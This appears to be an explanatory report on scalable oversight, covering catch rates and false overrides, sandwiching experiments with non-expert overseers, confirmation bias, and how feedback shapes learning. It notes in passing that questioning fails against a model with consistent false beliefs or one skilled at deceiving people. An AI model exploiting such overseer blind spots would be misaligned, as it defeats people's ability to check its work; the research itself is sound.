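# Can practice and domain knowledge help weaker overseers keep up with stronger AI?

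## What the oversight gap is and how to tell whether it is closing

An overseer is a person or an AI model that judges the output of another system and can accept or reject it. Much of the training and checking of AI depends on overseers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, raters score a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they scored highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that this method works very well as long as raters can tell good behaviour from bad, but that nobody can reliably rate a million lines of complicated code. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can supervise a system that is better than they are at the task.

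The oversight gap is the difference between how well an overseer judges a system's outputs and how well someone with full knowledge of the answers would judge them. The gap can change because people who check AI answers every day may get better at it through practice, study or better tools, while the systems they check also get better.

Suppose a wholesaler sends a shop owner with no legal training a signed offer of two hundred chairs at a fixed price, with a promise to keep the offer open until the end of the month. She pays nothing for that promise. A week later the wholesaler withdraws the offer, and she asks a chatbot whether he can do that. The chatbot says yes, because a promise to keep an offer open isn't binding unless the other side gave something in return. That is the general rule, but it doesn't apply to this sale of goods in most US states. They have adopted an exception, set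 out in the Maine Legislature's *§2-205. Firm offers*, under which a merchant who promises in a signed record to hold an offer open cannot revoke it during the stated time, up to three months, on the ground that he got nothing in return. The chatbot's answer reasons correctly from a real rule, and nothing in it would make her suspect an exception.

Chatbots do make mistakes of roughly this kind. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots in early 2026 on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law. ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2) got all twenty questions on the formation of contracts right, but only seven of ten on court orders to perform a contract, where a 2018 amendment had changed the law. Meta AI got five of those ten right. Across all 60 scenarios, it gave 19 wrong verdicts while reporting confidence of at least 9 out of 10. Ten questions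 is a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a non-lawyer could not have used the stated confidence to tell the good verdicts from the bad.

Many people don't try to tell right AI answers from wrong ones. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit users who took legal advice from AI. Only a minority verified the advice, and some acted on it because it read like a lawyer's and reassured them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) adds that people without lawyers write the questions most likely to get a wrong answer and are also the least able to notice one.

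### When judging is easier than answering

Judging an answer often takes less skill than producing it. Otherwise, overseeing a stronger system would be close to hopeless. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives two reasons for this difference. The psychological reason is that people recognise a name on a list more easily than they recall it unprompted. The computational reason has its roots in the theory of P versus NP, which concerns problems, such as sudoku, whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. Our shop owner would benefit too if the chatbot had cited the firm-offer section, because she could read it in a minute but would never have found it herself.

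The advantage shrinks quickly once the overseer must judge a single answer and has nothing to compare it with. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested language models on exam questions and competition mathematics. The models had to pick the right answer from a list, check one proposed answer, or answer from scratch. Picking from a list was by far the easiest. Checking was almost as hard as answering from scratch, and the smaller models were worse at it. The study did not test people, but its smaller models are in the position of a weaker overseer.

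Omissions are harder still to check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that judging a given answer is different from listing everything that would count as acceptable, because the judge has to produce the list herself. The shop owner needs such a list to assess "he may withdraw", since she has to know the exceptions to the rule, and anyone who could list those could have answered the question without the chatbot. The paper also discusses a contrary finding from software testing, where language models wrote correct tests more reliably than they could tell correct tests from faulty ones. It is therefore unsafe to assume that checking an answer will be easier than producing one on a new kind of task.

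### What an overseer can get better at

Suppose the shop owner judges several hundred such answers and improves. At least three different things could have happened.

She may have learned some contract law, which is subject knowledge and would help her just as much with a human adviser's mistakes. She may instead have gained output familiarity, which is knowledge of how chatbots go wrong, for example that they tend to state superseded law very confidently. Or she may have become better at the checking procedure itself, which involves knowing what to ask the system and what to look up.

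*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) includes a transcript that shows procedural skill, again in law. A deed restricts farmland to two-acre lots with single-family houses, and a participant has to say which of four legal terms describes the restriction. When the participant asked the AI assistant directly, it gave a term that was not among the four. The participant cleared the conversation, asked for definitions of the terms one by one, and then asked which of them a limit on lot size would be. After clearing the conversation again, the participant asked the whole question with all four options. Both approaches led to the correct answer, "negative covenant", and neither required the participant to know any law.

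In a second transcript from the same paper, this procedure did not make up for the participant knowing nothing about the topic, a 1939 experiment on leadership styles. The question was which style got the most work out of the people in the experiment. The participant again cleared the conversation between questions and put the options as separate true-or-false statements. The assistant answered "false" to the correct one, authoritarian leadership, with a fluent explanation, and the participant chose democratic leadership.

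Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, similarly distinguishes content from procedure. For example, someone might check a claim that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, when the only trial used trained athletes. They could remember the verdict on the drink, which is content, or learn to ask whether the people studied are the people the claim is about, which is a procedure that works on any topic. Trattner adds that people seldom notice unprompted that a new case calls for a rule they know, so the wide reach of such a procedure is a hypothesis that needs experimental testing.

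The distinction matters because the three gains should differ in how long they last and where they apply. Knowledge of contract law stays useful when a new model comes out, though it won't help with a medical question. Familiarity with one model's habits might help across subjects but lose its value with the next release. If an experiment reports only a rise in accuracy, we can't tell how long the gain will last or whether it will carry over to other subjects.

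### Catch rate, false overrides and the break-even point

Suppose each question has two possible answers, so that rejecting one means choosing the other, and let *a* be the share of questions the AI gets right. Accuracy alone also doesn't show two other rates. The catch rate *q* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the overseer corrects, and the false override rate *f* is the share of its right answers that she rejects. To compute either rate, experimenters need the ground truth, meaning the correct answers, which they know and the overseer doesn't.

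She can end up right in two ways. She accepts a right answer, which happens on *a*(1 − *f*) of the questions, or she rejects a wrong one, which happens on (1 − *a*)*q* of them. Hence:

accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*q*

An overseer who accepts everything has *q* = *f* = 0 and scores *a*. This is the deference baseline. Subtracting *a* from the formula leaves (1 − *a*)*q* − *af*, so she beats the baseline only if:

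(1 − *a*)*q* > *af*

An overseer must remove more errors than she introduces. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls an equivalent condition Human Correction, which requires the AI to be wrong more often than right in the cases where a person overrules it.

Dividing through gives *q*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*), so the required ratio of catch rate to false override rate rises as the AI becomes more accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) pooled ten datasets on which the AI was right 77% of the time. At that accuracy, an overseer's catch rate has to be more than 3.3 times her false override rate. If the AI is right 90% of the time, it has to be more than nine times as high.

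Suppose the shop owner now judges 1,000 answers from an AI with *a* = 0.90, so 900 are right and 100 are wrong. At first she catches 40% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones. After practice, she catches 60% of the wrong answers and rejects 2% of the right ones.

| | *q* | *f* | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
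| Before practice | 0.40 | 0.05 | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| Only *q* improves | 0.60 | 0.05 | 60 | 45 | 91.5% |
| Only *f* improves | 0.40 | 0.02 | 40 | 18 | 92.2% |
| After practice | 0.60 | 0.02 | 60 | 18 | 94.2% |

Before practice, she scores slightly worse than if she had accepted every answer unread, even though she catches two errors in five. After practice, she scores well above that baseline. A judge with full knowledge would score 100%, so her oversight gap has fallen from 10.5 points to 5.8. The middle rows show, probably to the reader's surprise, that cutting false overrides by three percentage points raises her score more than increasing the catch rate by twenty. This is because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

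If an overseer's rejections are unrelated to whether the AI is right, then *q* = *f*, and any rejecting lowers her score as long as the AI is right more than half the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also concludes, by a different argument, that a person who judges at chance should always defer.

Real overseers can be less accurate than the AI overall and still be useful, because they can be right where it is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI answers to 3,957 safety-related questions. The AI model Sonnet got 65.3% right. On 12.7% of the questions, a committee of three unassisted raters was right and Sonnet was wrong, and on 15.5% Sonnet was right and the committee was wrong. Always replacing Sonnet's answer with the committee's would therefore have lowered accuracy to 62.5%, even though the committee was right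 on more than a third of the questions Sonnet got wrong.

Other studies use different names for these quantities. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which corresponds to 1 − *q*, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which corresponds to *f*. The ratios in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) look similar but cover only advice that differs from the person's own first answer, so they leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake from the start.

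The break-even condition also assumes that all errors are equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the condition becomes *k*(1 − *a*)*q* > *af*. The unpractised shop owner meets it once *k* exceeds 1.125. For a monitor looking for dangerous behaviour, *k* may be very large, so the monitor can still be worth using even if it has a low catch rate and raises many false alarms.

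### What a learning curve needs

An overseer's learning curve plots *q* and *f* against the number of answers she has judged. Drawing one takes more data than most studies collect.

A test of whether practice improves oversight has to follow the same people over time. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, John and colleagues found that those who had repeatedly met fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had met none. Meeting fabrications may have taught the students to check, but students who check more also find more fabrications. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two explanations.

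Estimating *q* also takes many trials, because only the AI's wrong answers provide information about it. With *a* = 0.90, a hundred judgments include about ten wrong answers. An experimenter would need about 48 wrong answers before practice and 48 after, or about 960 judgments in total, for a rise from 0.40 to 0.60 to be twice its standard error. Adding more errors to the test saves time but can change how people behave. Trattner notes from earlier research on automation that people who have experienced an aid's failures check its advice more.

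The AI being overseen must stay the same throughout. Otherwise, an overseer who accepts every answer will seem to improve whenever the AI does, even though they never catch an error. The final test should use new questions and take place some time after practice, because scores during practice are a poor guide to what people retain.

When the overseer is itself a model, researchers usually measure something else, namely how much a stronger model can learn from it. Burns and colleagues train a small model on correct answers and let it label new examples, mistakes included. They train a strong model on those labels and record its score. Then they train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is:

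PGR = (strong model's score with weak labels − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the ceiling (the strong model trained on correct labels) is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. When the weak score is close to the ceiling, small changes in the strong model's score change the PGR a lot. If the weak model scored 78%, for example, one extra point would raise the PGR by 0.5. The PGR also doesn't measure whether the overseer learns, because the weak model doesn't change.

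### Sandwiching

All of these measures require someone who knows the right answers, and the worry about scalable oversight is that one day nobody will know them. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to study that situation in advance. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, so its ability is sandwiched between theirs. They then ask the less capable group to get expert-quality work out of the model without help from the experts. For example, people who can't code might try to get good programs from the model, or people who know only one language might try to get good translations.

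Bowman and colleagues describe the design as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts question, prompt or retrain the model until they are convinced that it performs well. They may not use expert advice, or even reference works that experts wrote. The experts then score the result. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and repeat the process. They want a technique that works on the first attempt without experts to score the result, because people would have to use it that way on a system that outperformed every expert.

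Early readers of the proposal objected that the problem is old. Business owners who know no law have always had to write contracts with lawyers who don't know the business, and these contracts are usually worse than those an owner trained in law would write. That is a reason to expect slow progress, though an overseer can clear an AI's memory and ask it the same question again, which a client cannot do with a lawyer.

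The ban on expert help makes learning harder to study. The simplest way to train an overseer is outcome feedback, which means telling her the correct answer after each judgment. Bowman and colleagues did this in their first experiment and acknowledged that it departed from the design, since real overseers of a superior system would not have the correct answers. For later work, they suggested letting people practise on one task and testing them on another. This practice helps only if the skill carries over to the second task.

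## What non-experts achieve in a single session

Bowman and colleagues carried out the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people. Five answered exam questions and five answered reading questions, all with help from a chatbot they could question however they liked. Anthropic had built the chatbot on a 52-billion-parameter language model that was weak by today's standards.

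The exam questions came from MMLU, a test set for language models that draws on practice papers for school, university and professional exams. The reading questions came from QuALITY, where each question is about a story of some 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes, so they needed the chatbot to find the relevant passages. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

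| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the chatbot, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot did far better than people alone. They also beat the chatbot alone by about ten points, even when the researchers used their best prompting method, which had the chatbot reason through each question twenty times and keep the most promising attempt.

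These averages cover eight people. Bowman and colleagues dropped the best scorer from each group, because one had answered 84% of the exam questions correctly without help and the other 89% of the reading questions. They could not fully rule out cheating but thought it more likely that the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Sandwiching needs overseers who are worse than the model, and these two were better. They admit that dropping the two also makes it harder to see cases where the chatbot doesn't help.

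The chatbot also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. Some of that confidence was misplaced. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions but was right on 81% of them.

These participants had a chance to learn, since they saw the correct answer after every question. Five of the eight did better in the second half of their questions with the chatbot than in the first, and the average gain was 0.7%. But with eight people and 50 questions in each half, the standard error on the change is about three percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five points.

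In their notes, though, they described learning to trust the chatbot on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, which is what the previous section called output familiarity. They may have learned this within the first couple of dozen questions, too early for a comparison of the first and second halves to show it, or it may not have helped them much.

### Checking the chatbot or filling its gaps

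Suppose a nurse takes the exam test with the chatbot's help. She answers the medical questions from memory and copies the chatbot's answers to everything else. If she is more accurate than the chatbot on the medical questions, the pair will outscore either one alone, even though she checked none of its answers.

A rough calculation suggests that people could have reached the whole MMLU result by answering the questions they knew and copying the chatbot on the rest. People alone would score 57.2% if they knew the answers to 43% of the questions and guessed on the other 57%. If they instead copied the chatbot on that 57%, and it was right on 57.2% of those questions, they would score 75.6%. They actually scored 75.4%. The closeness of the match shouldn't be given much weight, because the calculation assumes that people can always tell which answers they know and that the chatbot does equally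 well on the questions they find hard. Still, a team can get a score like this without checking any of the chatbot's answers.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of the strategy in Bowman's transcripts and in those from a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues add that accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. It was lower when they had cleared the chatbot's memory at least once, although participants had recommended this as a way to cross-examine it.

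People talk longer about hard questions and also get them wrong more often, so none of this shows that talking to the chatbot made people worse. The pattern fits the nurse's strategy, since someone who knows the answer doesn't need to ask, but it would also fit careful questioning that often failed. Recchia and colleagues claim only that people answering the questions they knew and deferring on the rest probably contributed to the gains.

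The reading questions showed no such pattern. Participants sent 4.5 messages on average whether they ended up right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that the nurse's strategy is little use on these questions, because nobody can answer from memory about a story they haven't had time to read. Participants did have the text, and in several notes they described asking the chatbot for a quotation or a distinctive detail and then searching the story for it.

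In one transcript, the question was what a space captain called Dennis had lost, besides money, because of a night of pleasure. The participant took details from different answer options and asked the chatbot separately whether Dennis was ever mugged, whether he had a girlfriend and whether he went into rehab. When asked about the mugging, the chatbot replied "Yes" and then described a space battle. The participant still chose the correct option, which didn't include a mugging.

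That looks much more like oversight, but it depended on people having the source and reading better than the chatbot did. People without a time limit scored 93.5% on these questions, far above the chatbot's best score.

Commenters on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, an Alignment Forum essay, disagree about how much the experiment shows. One writes that sandwiching "worked wonderfully". Another replies that people and chatbots happened to be good at different things, so the pair should lose its advantage over the AI once the AI is better at everything. This critic is more impressed that people with the chatbot beat people alone, because they must have got knowledge from it that they lacked. But the critic also asks whether experts had labelled the chatbot's training data, since that would mean experts had already done part of the overseeing.

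Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, supports the critic's first point. When the person was better than the AI, the pair tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone.

### Questions that few people can answer

If the gain on MMLU came mostly from what people already knew, it should disappear on subjects they know nothing about. Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and gave each person four two-choice questions, one per subject. The AI (GPT-3.5) had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand. Participants answered on their own,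 questioned the AI without using the web, and then answered again.

Everyone first completed a tutorial, which took a median of 18 minutes. It taught the techniques that Bowman's team had credited for their participants' success, such as asking for specific facts first, asking about each option in a separate true-or-false question, and clearing the AI's memory in between. It also tested whether people understood the instructions.

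Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the AI and 71% afterwards. If they had always accepted its original answer, they would have scored 75%, and this 4-point difference is small but statistically significant.

The participants saw 192 wrong answers from the AI and ended up right on 72 of them, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 18% of the AI's right answers, which is their false override rate. Their catch rate was about twice their false override rate, but with an AI that is right 75% of the time, it would have to be three times as high to match the deference baseline.

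The 37.5% figure overstates how well participants did. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations behind it and found that in 20 of them the AI had switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 12, participants had made a slip, broken the rules, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of all the wrong answers, participants drew out a contradiction or pieced the right answer together from the AI's replies.

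Some people with no knowledge of the subject can catch an AI's errors just by questioning it. But Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that looking for contradictions works only on an AI that contradicts itself. It would fail against a model whose false beliefs are consistent, or one that is good at deceiving people.

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether the participants' techniques worked without the participants. They showed GPT-3.5 one conversation from each participant and told it to question itself in the same way on 72 new questions, of which it normally got 75% right. None of the conversations raised its score by the ten percentage points they had set as a target. The best result was 84.9%, but they suspect that these unusually long conversations mainly gave the model more steps in which to reason. GPT-3.5 may also have imitated the techniques poorly, so this is weak evidence that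 the techniques are worthless. Still, the test gave no sign that participants had found a method that works without them.

Before questioning the AI, half of the participants read two short arguments it had written, one for each option. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the other participants' 69%. But when the AI's original answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right significantly more often. They also shifted less towards the AI's answer overall. A likely reason is that people who hear only the AI's side have to think of objections themselves, and can't think of many if they don't know about surgery.

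Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so another experiment needs to confirm the result. People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, because the others trusted the AI more and the AI was usually right. When an AI is mostly right, a scoring system that counts every question equally will often give higher scores to people who trust the AI than to people who scrutinize it, even if the errors are what we care about.

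### Twenty minutes of online research

Participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. For a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers through Upwork, all of whom had done well enough on a trial version. Each worked through 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability for every option, read an answer written by GPT-4 and revised their probabilities. Then they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and revised their probabilities again. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly.

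Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. That half averaged 73%, and the others averaged 74%. Neither group beat the deference baseline, even with about 16 hours of research per person.

Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and also scored 73% overall. Two of them got about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the answers, while two others got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer lowers good researchers' scores, but someone should test the idea on a larger group.

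Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, though the shift was smaller than when it was right. One participant, stuck on a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Another found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it must be correct.

This could happen with the shop owner from the previous section, whose chatbot told her that the wholesaler could withdraw his offer. If she looked up the general rule behind that answer, she would find many accurate pages confirming it. Each one would make her more confident, and she might never come across the exception for merchants.

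Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Some of the increase may have been reasonable. If an AI is right three times out of four and a search turns up nothing against it, the searcher should become a little more confident, provided the search would probably have found any error. These searches would often have missed an error. On the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

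Bonuses for correct answers didn't solve the problem either. The first 67 participants received a fixed fee, and the other 39 could also earn $15 for each correct answer. The second group averaged about 75%, roughly what they would have scored by agreeing with GPT-4 every time. They also had looser time limits and clearer instructions, so the study can't isolate the effect of the bonus.

Having worked or studied in law or medicine made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about the effect of subject knowledge, because only ten people in the whole study reported experience in law and 16 in medicine, and the analysis compared their scores on all the questions, including the ones on Lojban.

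Recchia and colleagues caution that their results "say little" about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. They tested two simple kinds of help on two-option questions, and they could not guarantee participants' effort. They expect that stronger methods might do better, and that the bias might be weaker where judging is easier, such as when the judges are experts.

Given those limits, the two sets of experiments are fairly consistent. Bowman's participants beat their chatbot where they knew things it didn't or could read a text better than it could. Recchia's participants had little of either advantage, and on average they did no better than the AI alone. They showed some skill at catching errors, but they rejected right answers at least as often as they corrected wrong ones. As models learn more, overseers have less knowledge that the models lack, so success like that of Bowman's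 team on MMLU is a poor guide to later systems.

### Why one session can't show a learning curve

In the first of Recchia's experiments, participants scored 55% before a conversation with the AI and 71% after it, on the same questions. The rise measures how much they gained from the AI on those questions. It isn't improvement with practice, and we can't tell from it whether anyone became better at judging the next answer.

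Four questions each were too few for participants to show much progress. Each participant saw one wrong answer, so an individual's catch rate could only be 0% or 100%. The wrong answer came first for about a quarter of the participants and last for another quarter. Comparing these two groups could show whether people catch more errors after a little practice, but with about 48 people in each, the catch rates would have to differ by 20 percentage points for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The comparison would also cover only half an hour and could not show whether people kept what they had learned.

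The experiment also cannot show whether the tutorial helped, because every participant took it. Bowman's participants had practised on 100 questions with the correct answers, while Recchia's had only been told what to do. This difference might explain why Bowman's participants did better, but their scores barely changed between the first half and the second, so any such learning must have happened early.

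The 48-question study comes closest to providing the data for a learning curve. Its 106 participants judged GPT-4's twelve wrong answers in a random order, which gives about 636 judgments of wrong answers in each half. Because the order was random, the two halves should be about equally hard. Recchia and colleagues designed the study to compare people with and without GPT-4's suggestions, and they report accuracy over all 48 questions together. Splitting their data by question order would show, with little work, whether weeks of practice had changed how often participants caught wrong answers.

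### When the model passes the experts

Sandwiching requires experts who are better than the model. Bowman and colleagues describe the experts' evaluation as an upper limit on the quality of supervision, and in their own experiment they used the answer keys of existing tests in its place. They put expert performance on MMLU at about 90%. Leading models have since scored higher, so MMLU questions can no longer be used for sandwiching with those models.

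The loss of the experts also distorts the overseers' scores. Suppose a model is right on 95% of 1,000 questions with two options each, the experts who write the answer key are right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The key will then mark 140 of the model's answers as wrong. The model really is wrong in 45 of these cases, and the experts are wrong in the other 95. An overseer who rejected only the model's 50 wrong answers would have caught every error, but she would get credit for 45 catches out of 140, a measured catch rate of 32%. An overseer who shared the experts' misconceptions would score much higher.

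For some tasks, the ground truth doesn't have to come from an expert. For the questions in their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues used one program to generate grammatical Lojban sentences, scrambled the words to make the wrong options, and used another program to confirm which options were right. They therefore didn't need a human expert who was better than the AI. But there is less need for a human overseer when a program can determine the answer.

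*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the observation that experts can often rule out a wrong answer even when none of them could find the right one. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart failure. Such judgments are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. If each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random, a model with accuracy *A* will choose the excluded option on (1 − *A*)/3 of the questions. A model that does so 5% of the time is right 85% of the time. This method identifies only a third of the model's errors, so measuring an overseer's catch rate would take about three times as many questions. The experts also have to be right about what they exclude.

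A third approach changes the standard of correctness to how well the result matches the user's wishes. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied the sandwich design to website specifications. Their system asks a non-expert a series of small multiple-choice questions about the site they want, and an AI then writes the specification. The researchers fixed a list of requirements in advance to represent the user's true wishes. With GPT-5 as the writer, the specifications met 67% of these requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary free-form conversation.

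This doesn't require anyone who knows more than the model, because the right answer is whatever the user wanted. But it doesn't help with questions of fact. In the main experiments, one AI model played the user and another did the scoring, so the results don't show whether people would get better at the task with practice.

Some of the work that people most want to oversee may have no answer key. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI agents doing safety research may produce results that rest on arguments humans cannot evaluate. A commenter on the Alignment Forum essay suggests that a proper test of sandwiching may have to wait for superhuman models, unless researchers let weak models oversee somewhat stronger ones. Experts could then stay ahead of the overseen system for longer, but the overseers would be models rather than people.

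## When repeated practice makes people better judges

Bowman's participants saw the correct answer after every question, and their scores still barely changed from the first half to the second. But fifty questions is very little practice compared with the thousands of judgments a nurse or an accountant makes in a few years of work. Psychologists have long studied which occupations make people better judges and which mostly make them more confident. The difference depends heavily on the feedback people get about their judgments.

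### How feedback could teach an overseer

Suppose the shop owner from the first section judges several hundred chatbot answers about contracts, and a lawyer tells her after each one whether the chatbot was right. She might start to notice that the wrong answers often state a general rule without asking whether the parties are merchants. A cue is a feature like this, which she can see before she hears the verdict and which is more common in wrong answers. The lawyer doesn't point out cues, so she has to compare many answers and guess which differences matter, and some of her guesses will be wrong.

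Even without finding a cue, she could learn where the chatbot is less reliable. If it is right on 48 of 50 questions about whether a contract exists, but on only 30 of 50 about what a court will order, she knows to check the second kind of answer with a lawyer.

Feedback can also teach an overseer when to trust her own judgment. Suppose she writes down her answer before reading the chatbot's, and the two disagree on 40 questions about sales and 40 about leases. If she was right on 8 of the sales questions and 26 of the lease questions, she should defer to the chatbot when they disagree about sales but keep her own answer when they disagree about leases. She would have no such record if she always read the chatbot's answer first.

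People can pick up cues without being able to name them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and compiled a list of signs, a few of which were the opposite of those in adults. Other nurses could then learn these signs from a course.

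The explanation that comes with an AI's answer can also help people learn. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, ran an experiment in which 628 people recommended exercises. Some participants read the reasons for the AI's choice. Others read why that choice was better than the one a person would probably have made. The second group improved significantly more at doing the task without the AI. The experiment covered only short-term learning, and choosing exercises better isn't quite the same as getting better at catching an AI's mistakes.

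People often seem not to keep track of how often the AI is right, even though this sounds easier than finding cues. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) analysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, their estimate didn't change.

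This may be less damning than it looks. Suppose someone starts with an expectation *p* that the AI will be right and gives it as much weight as *S* observations. After seeing *c* right answers and *w* wrong ones, their expectation should be:

(*Sp* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *w*)

With *p* = 75% and *S* = 10, one right answer should raise the expectation to 77.3%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 68.2%. A person who rounds to the nearest five would report 75% again after the right answer. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that rounding could explain some of the unchanged reports. They also found that participants were more likely to change their reports when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

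### Where experience teaches and where it misleads

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how badly experts' intuitions can fail, while Klein studied fire commanders whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree when they wrote together, but they agreed that skilled intuition requires a situation with valid cues and enough opportunity to learn them. A burning building gives signs that it is about to collapse, so an experienced commander's bad feeling about it deserves attention. A stock trader's intuition deserves less attention because any public information that predicted the price would already have changed it.

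Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau of the professions in which expertise develops. Livestock judges, grain inspectors and accountants did well. Court judges, psychiatrists and college admissions officers did poorly despite their experience. Some professions appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging whether customers' debts are recorded correctly but much worse at recognising fraud. Someone overseeing an AI could likewise be good at judging some parts of its work and bad at judging others.

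For an overseer, the first condition means that wrong AI answers must differ from right ones in a way that a person can see without knowing the answer. The chatbot's claim that the wholesaler could withdraw his offer looked just like a correct answer. Practice would have helped the shop owner catch the error only if the claim shared some feature with other wrong answers she had seen.

She also couldn't rely on feeling sure. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as certain about individual candidates afterwards. He called this the illusion of validity. It suggests that sending overseers a monthly accuracy score may do little to improve their next judgment, because they can't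 see from the score which judgments were wrong.

Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if accurate feedback is plentiful and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He was infecting patients by examining their tongues with his fingers, so his predictions of typhoid invariably came true.

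Hogarth and colleagues call an environment kind if the setting in which someone learns matches the setting in which they use what they learned, apart from random noise, and wicked if the two differ systematically. A personnel manager who sees only the performance of the people he hired is in a wicked environment, because he never finds out how the rejected candidates would have done.

The shop owner would have a similar problem if she consulted a lawyer only about the answers she rejected. In the first section's example, she judged 1,000 answers and at first rejected 85 of them, 40 wrong and 45 right. The lawyer would tell her that more than half of her rejections were mistakes, but she would hear nothing about the 60 wrong answers she had accepted. For example, she would buy her chairs elsewhere and never find out that the wholesaler had been bound by his offer. She would probably learn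 to reject fewer answers, which would lower her false override rate but could lower her catch rate too.

More feedback of the same kind wouldn't solve this. She would need the lawyer to check a random sample of the answers she accepted. Hogarth and colleagues note that people usually assume the cases they have seen match the ones they will face, and that even someone who knows cases are missing may have no clear way to correct for it.

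### Feedback in experiments with AI

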